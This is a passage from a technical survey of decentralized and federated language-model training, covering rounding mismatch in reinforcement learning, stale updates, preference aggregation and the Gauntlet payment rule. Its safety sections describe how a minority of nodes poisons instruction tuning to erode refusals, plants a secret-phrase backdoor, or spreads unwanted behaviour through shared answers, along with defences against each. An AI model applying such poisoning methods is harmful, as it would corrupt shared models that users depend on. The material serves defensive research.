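*Federated Multilingual Models for Medical Transcript Analysis* (2022) compared federated and central training language by language and found that federated training was competitive and sometimes better. Results for English, German and Spanish all improved when the model was trained on all the languages together. Groups with different data can therefore share a model without any of them getting worse results.

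Al Asif and colleagues also report results by language, but each language stays on a node of fixed speed, with English on the most active one. A high loss for a language could therefore mean that its node had too little weight, that its updates arrived late, or that the language is harder to predict. Repeating the run with the languages assigned to different nodes would separate the effects of speed and language. A central run on the same text with the promised weights would show how much of the difference is due to decentralized training.

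## Experiments with different hardware, rounding and delay

Two honest nodes can compute different updates even when they start from the same parameters, run the same code and train on the same examples. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round the result of every addition, so a total can depend on the order of its terms. In 32-bit arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000 again, because at that size the format can only store multiples of 8. Therefore

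(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0, but

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1.

### Why the order changes

A neural network's calculations consist mostly of long sums. A graphics processor splits each sum among its cores and adds up the partial results. The program that controls this, called a kernel, splits the sum to suit the chip and the batch size (the number of examples processed together). Nodes with different chips, software versions or batch sizes may therefore add the same numbers in different orders.

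Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes varying answers to changes in batch size, which depends on demand because a server processes different users' requests together. A common alternative explanation is that the result depends on which core finishes first, but when one chip repeated the same multiplication 1,000 times, the results agreed to the last bit. Finishing order can still affect training, where a common kernel for computing gradients adds numbers as the cores finish.

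The lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters the same question 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab used kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical throughout. These kernels are slower. In a test with a smaller model, they took 42 seconds for a job that normally takes 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work.

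Rounding differences can change a model's answers without making them worse overall. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested a finished model with 1.5 billion parameters in three number formats. On problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, the model scored 22.6 percent in BF16 (the usual 16-bit format), 20.1 percent in FP16 (a more precise 16-bit format) and 22.3 percent in 32-bit arithmetic. When it could write longer answers, it scored 29.9, 30.9 and 28.4 percent respectively. No format was consistently better, so for a finished model the rounding differences behave like noise. They can do more damage during training, when errors in one step affect the next.

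### Two copies of one model

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. In a decentralized run, some nodes (samplers) write the answers and others (trainers) compute updates from them. Samplers and trainers usually run different software, because software designed for generating text does it much faster than training software does. As a result, a sampler and a trainer with identical parameters give the same answer slightly different probabilities.

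The probability ratio measures this difference:

ratio = trainer's probability of the answer / sampler's probability of the answer.

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so gaps in log-probability add up over the tokens. If an answer has 10,000 tokens and the trainer's log-probability is 0.001 higher for each one, the gaps add up to 10, and the ratio of the two probabilities is e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If each gap is instead +0.001 or −0.001 at random, the typical total is 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, which changes the ratio by about 10 percent.

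The standard update formula assumes that the trainer's own copy of the model generated the answers. Suppose that copy would give answers A and B equally often, but the sampler gives A 60 times out of 100, so the update counts A too heavily. Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by the ratio of its probability under the trainer's copy to its probability under the sampler. The ratio is 0.5/0.6 = 0.83 for A and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for B, so the 60 As and 40 Bs count as 50 each.

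When answers are long, a few very large ratios can dominate an update, so engineers often cap them. Capping makes training steadier but brings back some of the bias, always in the same direction, because it reduces the weight of answers that the sampler generated too rarely.

### When rounding makes training collapse

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) loaded the same 32-billion-parameter model into a widely used sampling program and a widely used training program. For some tokens, the sampling program gave a probability of 1 and the training program gave 0. They changed the sampling program to report the exact probabilities it used and to compute the model's last layer in 32-bit arithmetic, but the gap remained. They then weighted each token by the ratio of the training program's probability to the sampling program's, up to a cap, which improved the training results.

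The size of the mismatch depends on the task and the set-up, according to their later talk, *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems* (2026). For a 0.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, the largest gap in a token's probability was about 0.4 instead of 1. The largest gap in an answer grew with the answer's length and with how differently the two programs divided the model among processors. The mismatch may be negligible on simple tasks. In a test where it was small, the correction did not always help but did no harm.

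Yao and colleagues also deliberately increased the mismatch by running the sampler with 8-bit numbers, which is faster. This lowered performance unless the trainer corrected for the mismatch, in which case performance matched that of a corrected 16-bit sampler. The result is encouraging for networks with weak machines, because a large mismatch need not ruin training if the trainer can correct for it. However, the correction requires the sampler to report the probabilities it actually used.

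Thinking Machines Lab compared three training runs on mathematics problems, with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. Without importance weighting, the reward collapsed around step 318, as the difference between sampler and trainer rose sharply. Training went smoothly with importance weighting, and also without correction when the lab made the sampler and trainer agree to the last bit. This third run is the best evidence that the numerical difference caused the collapse, though three runs are too few to show how often such a collapse would happen.

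In the run with importance weighting, the average gap between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities on the sampler's own answers stayed around 0.001. If the gap is per token, it adds up to about 4.1 over a 4,096-token answer, and the trainer's probability for such an answer would typically be only about a sixtieth of the sampler's. Training can therefore succeed even when the probability ratio for a whole answer is far from 1.

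### More precise numbers

BF16 and FP16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses more of them for range and fewer for precision. The smallest number above 1 that each format can represent is 1.0078 in BF16 and 1.00098 in FP16. Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between sampler and trainer was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16. The mismatch also grew much faster with answer length in BF16.

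To test the effect on training, the researchers selected 1,460 mathematics problems that a model with 1.5 billion parameters could already solve in 20 to 80 percent of attempts. A sound training method should bring the model's accuracy on these problems close to 100 percent. They tried several methods in two training programs, VeRL and Oat. GRPO, the standard method here, scores each answer relative to the other answers to the same problem.

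| Method | Format | Peak accuracy on the training problems | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without correction | BF16 | 73% (VeRL), 84% (Oat) | Collapsed |
| GRPO, each token weighted by its capped ratio | BF16 | 82% (VeRL), 88% (Oat) | Collapsed later |
| GRPO, whole answers weighted, those with a ratio above 3 discarded | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Simple importance weighting | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

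Yao and colleagues proposed the second method, so their correction can delay a collapse without preventing it. Weighting each token separately leaves some bias because the sampler's earlier tokens have already influenced which token comes next. Weighting whole answers avoids most of this bias, but the ratios vary so much that learning is slow.

When Qi and colleagues trained in BF16 but sampled in 32-bit arithmetic, training was also stable, which suggests that imprecise training alone does not cause the collapse. However, 32-bit sampling was nearly three times slower. FP16 has its own risk, because it can't store numbers above about 66,000, and values in very large models may exceed this limit.

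In the runs that collapsed, the mismatch between the two copies grew beforehand, until one gave some tokens a probability near 1 and the other gave them a probability near 0. Training seems to have amplified rounding errors that may have started as noise. Qi and colleagues suspect a bias in the optimisation but haven't confirmed it.

Even if a trainer corrects its updates perfectly, it optimises its own copy of the model, while users get answers from the sampler's copy. The stated objective is the reward of the sampler's copy, so the trainer is optimising a slightly different objective. Qi and colleagues suggest this is one reason the stable BF16 method scored 34 percent on the 2024 competition problems and the FP16 method scored 39 percent. But FP16 also made training more precise and faster to converge, so the 5-point difference can't measure the effect of the mismatch between copies alone.

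None of these failures required a decentralized network. Yao and colleagues used 32 processors of one type, and Qi and colleagues ran their main tests on eight. In a network with many kinds of chip, the mismatch could be larger and could vary between nodes, but these experiments did not test that.

### Answers from an outdated model

Delay also creates a mismatch, because the trainer's parameters keep changing while the sampler generates answers. The *Rollout Correction* documentation for verl, a widely used training program, lists outdated samplers as one cause of unstable training. verl corrects for them by applying importance weights and rejecting some answers.

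*INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model to solve mathematics and coding problems. A trusted cluster computed the updates, and outside contributors' machines around the world generated the answers it trained on. Sending the 62 gigabytes of parameters to these machines took 14 minutes on average. In an experimental run with shorter answers, the cluster had enough checked answers about 22 minutes later, or 36 minutes after it began sending the parameters. It finished a training step every 22 minutes, so the answers were about two steps old when it used them. Each step contained eight optimiser updates, so the delay was about 16 updates.

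Before the main run, the organisers tested delay on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. With delays of up to four steps, its reward rose just as it did without delay. That test allowed only 2,048 tokens, compared with about 32,000 in the main run, so gaps had little room to add up. *INTELLECT-2* leaves delays of more than two steps in large runs to further study.

As one of several safeguards in the main run, the organisers had the trainer recompute log-probabilities with its own software, because the sampling program's values proved numerically unstable. This gives a reliable comparison between the trainer's old and new parameters, but it does not correct the mismatch between the two programs' log-probabilities. Yao and colleagues found that recomputing alone can fail for this reason.

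*INTELLECT-2* also capped the ratio between a token's new and old probability at 4 for tokens in answers that scored below average. Standard GRPO has no upper limit on this ratio for such tokens, so one that has become 100 times more probable since it was sampled can count 100 times as much and cause a huge update. The cap made training much more stable.

Gradients still grew over time in the larger models, so the organisers scaled down any gradient with a norm above 0.1. This postponed the instability but didn't remove it. They don't show how much of the instability came from delay. They trace one collapse to torch.compile, a tool that generates faster kernels, probably because one of those kernels was faulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model collapsed with the tool and remained stable for 1,200 steps without it. A faulty kernel can repeat the same error, whereas the errors from ordinary changes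 in the order of addition vary with the inputs.

The finished model scored 78.8 percent on the 2024 competition problems, up from 76.6 percent before the run. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 83.4 to 81.5 percent, probably because the training covered only mathematics and coding. The model also did not reliably learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, although it was rewarded for doing so. The organisers suggest that a stronger reward might have helped. Neither shortfall is evidence that delay caused drift. Without a 32-billion-parameter run in which the answers were always fresh, the effect of delay cannot be separated from that of the chosen rewards.

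In *INTELLECT-2*, a single cluster computed all the updates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, used four trainers that each took several local steps between exchanges, as in DiLoCo. The samplers received new parameters only at the end of each round, so their answers became more outdated as each trainer changed its own copy. The longest stable rounds they found had eight local steps for three Qwen models and four for a Llama model, compared with 500 in the original DiLoCo experiment on ordinary text. In most cases, these rounds of four or eight steps gave results close to those of exchanging after every step.

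A delay of 16 updates in one run isn't directly comparable with eight local steps in another, because a model changes less per update when its step size is smaller. *INTELLECT-2* used a step size of 0.0000003, a tenth of what Miahi and Belilovsky describe as typical for reinforcement learning. In *ECHO-2* (2026), the operator chooses the permitted delay, and a formula then gives the total speed the samplers need to keep the trainer supplied.

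### Updates too small for 16 bits

BF16 is so coarse that it can round away a whole update. A parameter generally keeps its stored value unless it changes by at least about 1/256 of its size. In reinforcement learning with Adam, a typical update is about as large as the learning rate, often 0.000003. A parameter of 0.01 needs a change of about 0.00004 to alter its BF16 value, which takes about 13 updates in the same direction.

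Miahi and Belilovsky trained five models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters for 400 steps each. A typical step left the BF16 values of about 99 percent of the parameters unchanged, although about 99 percent of the gradient values were nonzero. The main reason is that most parameters are large compared with their updates. In all five models, at least 94 percent of the parameters had a magnitude above 0.00077, the point at which a typical update becomes too small to change the BF16 value.

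The effect on training depends on how the trainer stores the parameters. Suppose it stores them only in BF16, and 1,000 updates of 0.000003 each should raise a parameter from 0.01 to 0.013. Each update is too small to change the stored value, so the parameter stays at 0.01, and more updates of the same size would not help. This error is biased toward the parameters' old values, and it affects large parameters more than small ones.

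Trainers usually avoid this loss by keeping a master copy of the weights in 32-bit format and making a BF16 copy for calculations. Small updates accumulate in the master copy until they are large enough to change the BF16 value, so rounding delays their effect but does not erase them.

Miahi and Belilovsky use the same effect to reduce communication. In their method PULSESync, the trainer sends samplers only the BF16 values that have changed since the last transfer. For a model with 7 billion parameters, each transfer averaged 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. At the transfer speed reported in *INTELLECT-2*, that would take about 1.5 seconds instead of three minutes, so the samplers could work with much newer parameters. The trainer sends the new values rather than the differences, so rounding errors can't build up over transfers. In tests over the public internet, every sampler ended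 up with exactly the trainer's BF16 parameters, and accuracy improved steadily on mathematics and coding tasks.

A second method, PULSELoCo, reduces the traffic between trainers. Each trainer sends only the changes large enough to alter a BF16 value and keeps the rest in an error-feedback buffer. Unlike in the Covenant-72B run, this buffer doesn't decay. Trainers sent between 3.6 and 5.2 percent of the values in each round. Four models sometimes improved more slowly at first than with full exchange, but their final accuracy on mathematics problems was the same within the variation between runs.

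These tests used models with up to 7 billion parameters and did the calculations in BF16. Formats with 8 or 4 bits are generally coarser, so a trainer that stored its parameters only in one of them would probably lose even more of its updates.

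## Experiments on instruction following, preferences and safety

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers teach it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests through instruction tuning, in which they train it further on example requests paired with good responses. This stage uses far less text than the first, so a few hundred examples on one node can affect the result. In federated instruction tuning, each node usually keeps the original parameters fixed and trains a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional parameters. The server then averages the adapters from all the nodes.

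### Unsafe examples on a few nodes

In *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024) deliberately gave some nodes unsafe training examples. Ten nodes with 500 examples each trained Llama2-7B for 100 rounds. Seven nodes had data from ordinary conversations with chatbots, and three had harmful requests paired with responses that complied. They then tested the shared model on a standard set of harmful requests, using a classifier called MD-Judge to rate whether each response was safe. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, a set of general questions whose answers are scored out of ten by another language model.

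Without the attack, 66 percent of responses were safe. With three unsafe nodes, this fell to 26 or 11 percent, depending on which unsafe examples they held, while helpfulness stayed close to 4.2. When the honest nodes held a different collection of conversations, the share of safe responses fell from 43 percent to 12 or 6 percent, and helpfulness from 4.75 to 4.54 or 4.40. Networks of 50 and 100 nodes, again with 30 percent unsafe, also lost most of their safety.

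The starting safety scores were 66 percent in one run and 43 percent in the other, although no node misbehaved in either. The runs differed only in their honest conversations, so a low safety score does not prove sabotage.

*Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with a newer model, Llama3.1-8B, and varied the share of unsafe nodes. It used a different model to score helpfulness, so those scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones.

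| Nodes with unsafe examples | Safe responses to harmful requests | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 2.72 |
| 20% | 20.8% | 3.18 |
| 30% | 14.8% | 3.18 |
| 40% | 7.3% | 3.28 |
| 50% | 7.7% | 3.34 |

Helpfulness rose here, but it fell from 4.17 to 3.78 at 20 percent with the other collection of honest conversations, so ordinary scores don't always stay the same.

The unsafe nodes do damage out of proportion to their weight, with a fifth of the nodes causing about four fifths of the largest fall in the table. A likely reason is that ordinary conversations contain few harmful requests, so the unsafe nodes supply most of the examples of how to respond to one. Changes in these responses barely affect the honest nodes' loss, so their updates do little to restore safe behavior. A test of general questions won't detect the change either.

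This is a goal gap, not an aggregation gap, because the unsafe examples are part of the nodes' data and therefore part of F. One machine training on the pooled data would probably have the same problem, but its owner could read the examples and delete the bad ones. In a federated network, only a node's owner can see that node's examples.

A minority of nodes can also make the model too cautious. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) shows that malicious nodes can make the shared model refuse requests on a topic they choose.

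### Filtering updates and repairing the model

Robust aggregation rules reduce the influence of updates that differ from the rest. Ye and colleagues tested six such rules. Where safety had fallen to 26 percent, the best rule raised it to only 28 percent. They explain that learning to answer harmful requests in detail is much like learning to answer ordinary ones in detail, so the two kinds of update look similar. In a related test, one rule gave two honest nodes a weight of zero.

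Random selection made the task harder. The server picked three of the ten nodes per round, and with three unsafe nodes in the pool, about 18 percent of such picks contain two or three of them. Unsafe nodes are then the majority, so a rule based on the majority favours them.

Ye and colleagues had more success repairing the finished model. After the last round, the server trained the model for 500 steps on 1,000 examples of safe and helpful responses. When another language model wrote the examples, safety rose from 26 to 84 percent, and helpfulness was 4.23. When the damaged model wrote them itself, safety reached 73 percent, but helpfulness fell to 3.73.

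The repair does not require knowing which nodes caused the damage. However, 84 percent is well above the 66 percent that the network had reached without an attack, so the server imposed its own standard as well as restoring what the network had learned from the honest nodes. That is reasonable for dangerous requests but would be harder to defend on questions where the nodes legitimately differ. The repair is also limited to the problems covered by the server's examples.

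Tao and colleagues returned to filtering, with a classifier that uses the changes in an adapter's first layer to estimate whether a node has trained on unsafe examples. They train the classifier before the run on labelled updates from both safe and unsafe training, and the server then reduces the weight of suspicious nodes. With 30 percent unsafe nodes, the best older rule produced 21 percent safe responses, while the three versions of the new filter produced between 66 and 77 percent with little change in helpfulness. With the other set of honest conversations, however, one version cut helpfulness from 3.95 to 3.02.

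Their success and Ye and colleagues' finding that the two kinds of update look alike can both be right, because Ye and colleagues compared whole updates without labels, whereas the classifier was trained on labelled examples and used only one layer. Because it depends on labels, the classifier may miss kinds of unsafe data that were not in its training examples. Its estimates also become less reliable as the shared model changes, so two of the three versions fix each node's weight after the early rounds.

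A filter of this sort detects what a node trained on but can't show whether its owner meant harm. *FedDetox* (2026) deals with "unaware" nodes, whose owners mean no harm but whose devices hold toxic text. It proposes cleaning the data on the device before training. An honest node can then stay in the network and contribute its harmless examples, whereas reducing the node's weight at the server would lose some of that contribution. Cleaning on the device offers little protection against malicious owners, who control their own machines.

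### What FLock's 68 percent measures

Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety if the data are narrow. In *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate copy of the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on each of eight specialised datasets. Each dataset stood in for a government agency, with subjects such as law, medicine, finance and council meetings. Harmful requests succeeded 9.3 percent of the time against the original model and 13.5 to 16.2 percent of the time against the specialised models. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed within about one point of the original 85.8, but scores on a coding test fell by up to five points.

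When the eight nodes trained together through FLock, a network that uses a blockchain and paid validators, the success rate fell to between 6.3 and 8.5 percent. In this experiment, honest nodes with very different data together produced a safer model than any of them did alone.

The reported 68 percent reduction is the best of eight FLock results on a harder version of the test, in which a program searches for wording that gets past the model's refusals. The program succeeded 38.3 percent of the time against the original model and 12.1 percent of the time in that best result. In the worst of the eight, it succeeded 19.5 percent of the time, a reduction of 49 percent. The 68 percent figure measures how well the finished model resists manipulation by its users, not how well the training resists poisoning by nodes.

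The comparison doesn't include ordinary federated averaging on the same eight datasets, so it's unclear whether the blockchain and validators contributed to the improvement. None of the eight is a safety dataset.

Cheng and colleagues tested poisoning separately. One of eight nodes tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden response that appears only after a secret phrase. With FedAvg, SCAFFOLD and a third standard method, the backdoor's success rate reached about 90 percent within 40 rounds, while the MMLU score stayed at around 85.8. With FLock, the backdoor's success rate remained near zero for all 200 rounds, and the MMLU score rose above 86.6.

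In the unprotected runs, one node clearly changed the model's behaviour without lowering an ordinary score. The evidence for the defence is weaker because the experiment simulated the eight nodes on a single cluster of 64 processors, only one node attacked, and two of the four researchers are affiliated with FLock.io, the company behind the network.

Cheng and colleagues credit the validators with rejecting the attacker's updates. The poisoned models scored normally on general knowledge, so a validator could catch the backdoor only by testing for something else. The pay rule may discourage such tests. Validators deposit tokens, and the network averages their scores, weighted by deposit. A validator earns less the further its score is from that average. If a validator with a small deposit is the only one to find a hidden fault and gives the model a low score, it earns less than a validator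 with the same deposit that missed the fault.

### Brief answers or long ones

Organisers can reasonably insist on one kind of response to dangerous requests, but users want different things from many other requests. Developers often adjust a model to people's wishes through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. In the federated version, each node keeps its users' choices private and trains its own reward model on them. The server then combines either the reward models or the scores they produce.

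Suppose 60 percent of users want answers of 100 words and 40 percent want 300. A user's satisfaction is 1 at the preferred length and falls with the square of the distance from it:

satisfaction = 1 − (difference in words / 200)².

The result depends on how the organisers combine these preferences.

| Rule | Length of answer | Satisfaction of the 60% | Satisfaction of the 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
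| Highest average reward | 180 words | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Majority choice | 100 words | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Best result for the worse-off group | 200 words | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Separate models | 100 or 300 words | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging doesn't always produce a compromise. If 60 percent of users accepted only 100-word answers and 40 percent accepted only 300-word answers, an answer of 180 words would satisfy nobody. Giving everyone 100 words would produce the highest average satisfaction, and a majority vote would choose the same length. But averaging also counts how strongly people feel. If the 40 percent cared twice as much, 300 words would win by 0.8 to 0.6, while a majority vote would still choose 100. Replacing the shared model with a separate one for each group satisfies everyone, but each model learns from only part of the data.

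The disagreement in this example reflects real differences in users' tastes, so more training wouldn't remove it. Drift occurs if the training follows a different rule from the one the organisers promised. Suppose they promise to maximise the average, but the nodes whose users like brief answers take three times as many local steps. By the small-step formula, the weight of those users rises from 60 to 82 percent, and the answers shrink from 180 words to 136 even though users' tastes haven't changed.

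### Two measured comparisons

*Towards Federated RLHF with Aggregated Client Preference for LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of combining preferences from different nodes. Each node trained a selector, a model that picks the better of two answers. In one version, the server averaged all the selectors into one. In the other, it sorted the nodes into three or five equal clusters with similar preferences, trained one selector per cluster and let the selectors vote.

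The clustered version still trains a single language model, so it doesn't give each group what it wants. With three equal clusters in the example above, one would prefer brief answers, one would mostly prefer them and one would prefer long answers, so brief answers would win by two votes to one.

On summaries of online posts, where the nodes were 53 human labellers, the averaged selector did better than clustering in most tests. With the smallest selector, one language model's summaries beat human ones 87 percent of the time after training with the averaged version, and 78 percent with three clusters. Wu and colleagues point out that these labellers had met regularly to agree on their standards, so there was little disagreement for clusters to capture. With a different selector, though, three clusters did better, by 84 percent to 77.

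The second task used questions from Reddit, which the researchers divided among 200 simulated nodes. The larger of two language models beat GPT-4's answers 5.3 percent of the time with averaging and 5.6 percent with three clusters, but each figure has an uncertainty of about 0.3 points. The smaller model did better with averaging. The nodes also differed by subject, which doesn't mean they had opposing preferences, so these results are weak evidence about real disagreement.

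Opinion surveys are a sharper test because groups answer the same question differently. *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2025) treats each country as a node. The model predicts how people would answer a survey question, and each node returns a score for how well the prediction fits its population. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki argue that the rule for combining these scores determines "whose preferences are prioritized and whose are marginalized".

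*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) extends the same team's work to three language models and to demographic groups within the United States. One baseline trained each model only on the most common answer across all groups. When the task was to rank the possible answers by popularity, this lowered one model's average score from 0.461 to 0.339, and the score for the worst-served group from 0.434 to 0.329. A majority label leaves out the second and third choices, so a model trained on it can rank answers badly even for the majority. But when the task was to predict what share of people would choose each answer, the same training raised that model's average score.

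The proposed method gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. Two groups with average past scores of 0.8 and 0.6 receive weights of 12 and 88 percent. Once the scores are nearly equal, the server returns to a plain average. The worst-served group scored up to 28 percent higher than when the server used a plain average throughout. A rule based only on the lowest score usually gave a lower average, though for the smallest model it did better on one of the American tests, by 0.823 to 0.780.

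This method changes the weights on purpose, so the network has no fixed F. It also gives nodes a reason to misreport their scores, because the server can't see the data behind them. A group that claims to be dissatisfied could gain influence, much as a node can by exaggerating its gradients.

People in each country had answered only some of the questions, so a second model predicted every group's answers, and these predictions were the target in both training and testing. A high score therefore shows agreement with predicted opinions, which may differ from what people would say if asked.

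### Nodes that share answers instead of parameters

Some networks don't combine models. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from the company Gensyn in which each node keeps its own model, chooses its own tasks and applies its own reward. The nodes share only the text of their answers, and each one selects which of the others' answers to learn from. The nodes have no common objective F to drift from, but they can still pick up behaviors from one another.

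In the controlled experiment, eight nodes each trained a copy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model on arithmetic, logic and similar puzzles for 2,000 rounds. Each node learned from eight questions per round, with eight answers to each. Total reward was 562 when nodes learned only from their own answers, 854 when a quarter of the answers came from other nodes, 1,093 when half did and 946 when three quarters did. With three quarters shared, performance swung up and down as the models learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest that weaker nodes' answers held the stronger nodes back, and that the shared pool deteriorated because nodes took more from it than they contributed.

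Sharing may not account for the whole 94 percent gain. Nodes that shared could skip questions whose answers all earned the same reward, since these provide no training signal, while nodes working alone had to use every question they drew.

Correct formatting spread among the nodes without a reward of its own. The researchers had at first rewarded it separately, but stopped because it spread almost immediately. It was still rewarded indirectly, since the checking program gave credit only to answers it could read.

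All eight nodes used the same reward rules, so the experiment did not test conflicting aims. Amico and colleagues mention an image-model example in which some nodes rewarded attractive pictures and others rewarded pictures that matched their descriptions. The resulting models satisfied both aims, but the two hardly conflict.

Thousands of volunteers then joined a public trial, using their own machines and a choice of models. The 0.5-billion-parameter model did better in the network than alone after about 175 rounds. A stronger model with 0.6 billion parameters did about equally well either way. The nodes picked answers at random without removing uninformative ones, which may have limited the benefit.

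Malicious nodes can also exploit answer sharing. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied nodes that exchange answers and train with GRPO, the standard reinforcement-learning method in the rounding experiments. On mathematics and coding tasks, malicious nodes could make honest nodes' models adopt an unwanted behaviour with a success rate of up to 100 percent, in as few as 50 iterations.

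Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences, one that checks an answer's probability under the model and one that uses a language model to judge the answer. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long but still correct. A reward for correctness alone wouldn't discourage such answers either, and in a network whose users disagree about length, some honest nodes may prefer them.

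The probability check makes most sense where all the nodes run the same model. In a mixed network like Gensyn's public trial, an honest node with a different model may also produce answers that the other nodes' models assign low probability, and a strict check would discard those answers along with the poisoned ones.

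## The Gauntlet scoring rule and the run it paid for

Gauntlet is a payment rule that scores a node mainly by how much its update lowers the shared model's loss on a small sample of text. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule and a live run that used it to pay strangers to train a 1.2-billion-parameter language model. The run took place on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own token, TAO. According to *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), the network rewards them for contributing machine-learning models and for evaluating those of others.

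The model learned to predict the next token in FineWebEdu, a collection of educational web pages. The rule assigned text to nodes at random, so as long as the nodes trained only on that text, weighting them unequally could hardly have changed the objective. The main risk was therefore a payment gap.

### One round

According to *τemplar*, a guide to the project on the Learn Bittensor site, a round lasts 84 seconds. It goes as follows.

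1. Each node receives a random portion of the text. It may train on other text as well, but it must use this portion.
2. The node computes a gradient at the shared model, adds it to an error-feedback buffer and compresses the result into an update.
3. A short upload window opens at the end of the round. The node places its update in its own cloud storage, where everyone can read it. The validator ignores updates that arrive before or after the window.
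4. The validator picks a few nodes at random, measures what their updates do to the loss, and adjusts their scores. It runs cheaper checks on a larger group.
5. All the nodes download the updates of the 15 highest-scoring nodes, combine them in the same way and start the next round from the resulting model.

The compression method is DeMo (Decoupled Momentum Optimizer). After combining the updates, each node keeps only the sign of each value, so a parameter moves up or down by a fixed step, α, however large the value was. In the default procedure, nodes take no local steps between exchanges, so client drift in the narrow sense doesn't occur.

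### Loss before and after an update

The validator computes

LossScore = L(θ, D) − L(θ − βΔ, D),

where θ (theta) is the shared model, Δ is the node's update, D is a random sample of the training text and L is the loss on that sample. If the loss is 3.000 before the update and 2.998 after it, the score is 0.002. An update that raises the loss to 3.010 scores −0.010. As in the combined update, the validator uses only the signs of Δ.

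The test step β is smaller than α because one node's update is noisier than the average of 15. Lidin and colleagues found that larger test steps produced more negative scores and less consistent rankings. As a result, the validator measures a different step from the one the network takes. If a parameter is 0.4α away from its best value and β is half of α, the test step moves the parameter 0.1α past the best value, which is an improvement. The real step moves it 0.6α past, which is worse than not moving it.

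### Ranking over time

Raw scores are hard to compare across rounds because a node's score can change greatly from one round to the next even if the node behaves the same way. The validator could also test only five nodes per round. Suppose it tested the better of two nodes when all updates were lowering the loss by about 0.001, and the worse one when they were lowering it by about 0.004. Averaging the raw scores would rank the worse node higher.

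Gauntlet therefore ranks the five nodes and passes the ranking to OpenSkill, a rating system for multiplayer games (Joshy, 2024). OpenSkill treats each group of five as a match and gradually builds a LossRating for every node. This works if better nodes tend to win within a round, and Lidin and colleagues observed that nodes processing more data did get better scores.

Ranking ignores how much better one update is than another. A node whose update lowers the loss by 0.0031 gains as much from beating a rival at 0.0030 as from beating one at 0.0010. An operator therefore has a strong reason to overtake close competitors but little reason to extend a lead.

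The tests are also infrequent. Templar, the project that ran the training, says on its model card that up to 250 nodes could register. With five random picks per round, a node in a full network has its loss measured about once every 50 rounds, or every 70 minutes. It has a 36 percent chance of going 50 rounds without a test.

### Copied and duplicated updates

Anyone can read the nodes' uploads, so a node can skip training, copy another's update and submit it before the window closes. An operator can also register several times and upload one update under every name. In both cases the update may well lower the loss, so the LossScore alone would reward it.

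Gauntlet looks for a trace of the assigned text. An update usually helps most on the text that produced it, so an honest node's update should lower the loss further on its assigned portion than on a random sample. Each time the validator tests a node, it adjusts a running average, μ (mu):

new μ = γμ + (1 − γ) × sign(LossScore on assigned text − LossScore on random text).

The sign is +1 if the model improved more on the assigned text and −1 if it improved more on the random text. The constant γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. The average μ approaches 1 for a node that always gets +1 and hovers around 0.6 for one that gets it 80 percent of the time. For a copier, μ stays around zero because neither sample played any part in the update, so +1 and −1 are equally likely.

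But a copier's average doesn't stay at exactly zero. If γ were 0.9, it would typically stray from zero by about 0.23 in either direction. In November 2025 the developer joellidin merged a code change that gives a node a final score of zero if its average is below 0.10. At γ = 0.9, a copier's average would still be above 0.10 about a third of the time.

The test checks whether an update fits the assigned text, but it can't detect duplicates. An operator with two registrations could train one update on both assigned portions and upload it twice. Under the published formulas, both copies could pass.

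The test can also penalize productive nodes. If a node adds nine times as much text of its own choosing as it was assigned, the assigned text makes up only a tenth of its training data and has less effect on its update. The node can protect μ by giving the assigned text extra weight, but this does little to improve the model.

### Synchronisation and missed deadlines

A node that has missed some rounds computes its gradient on an outdated model. To detect this, each node uploads a few of its current parameters, two from every tensor (a block of the model's parameters). The validator compares N such values with its own:

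SyncScore = (1 / αN) × Σ |validator's value − node's value|.

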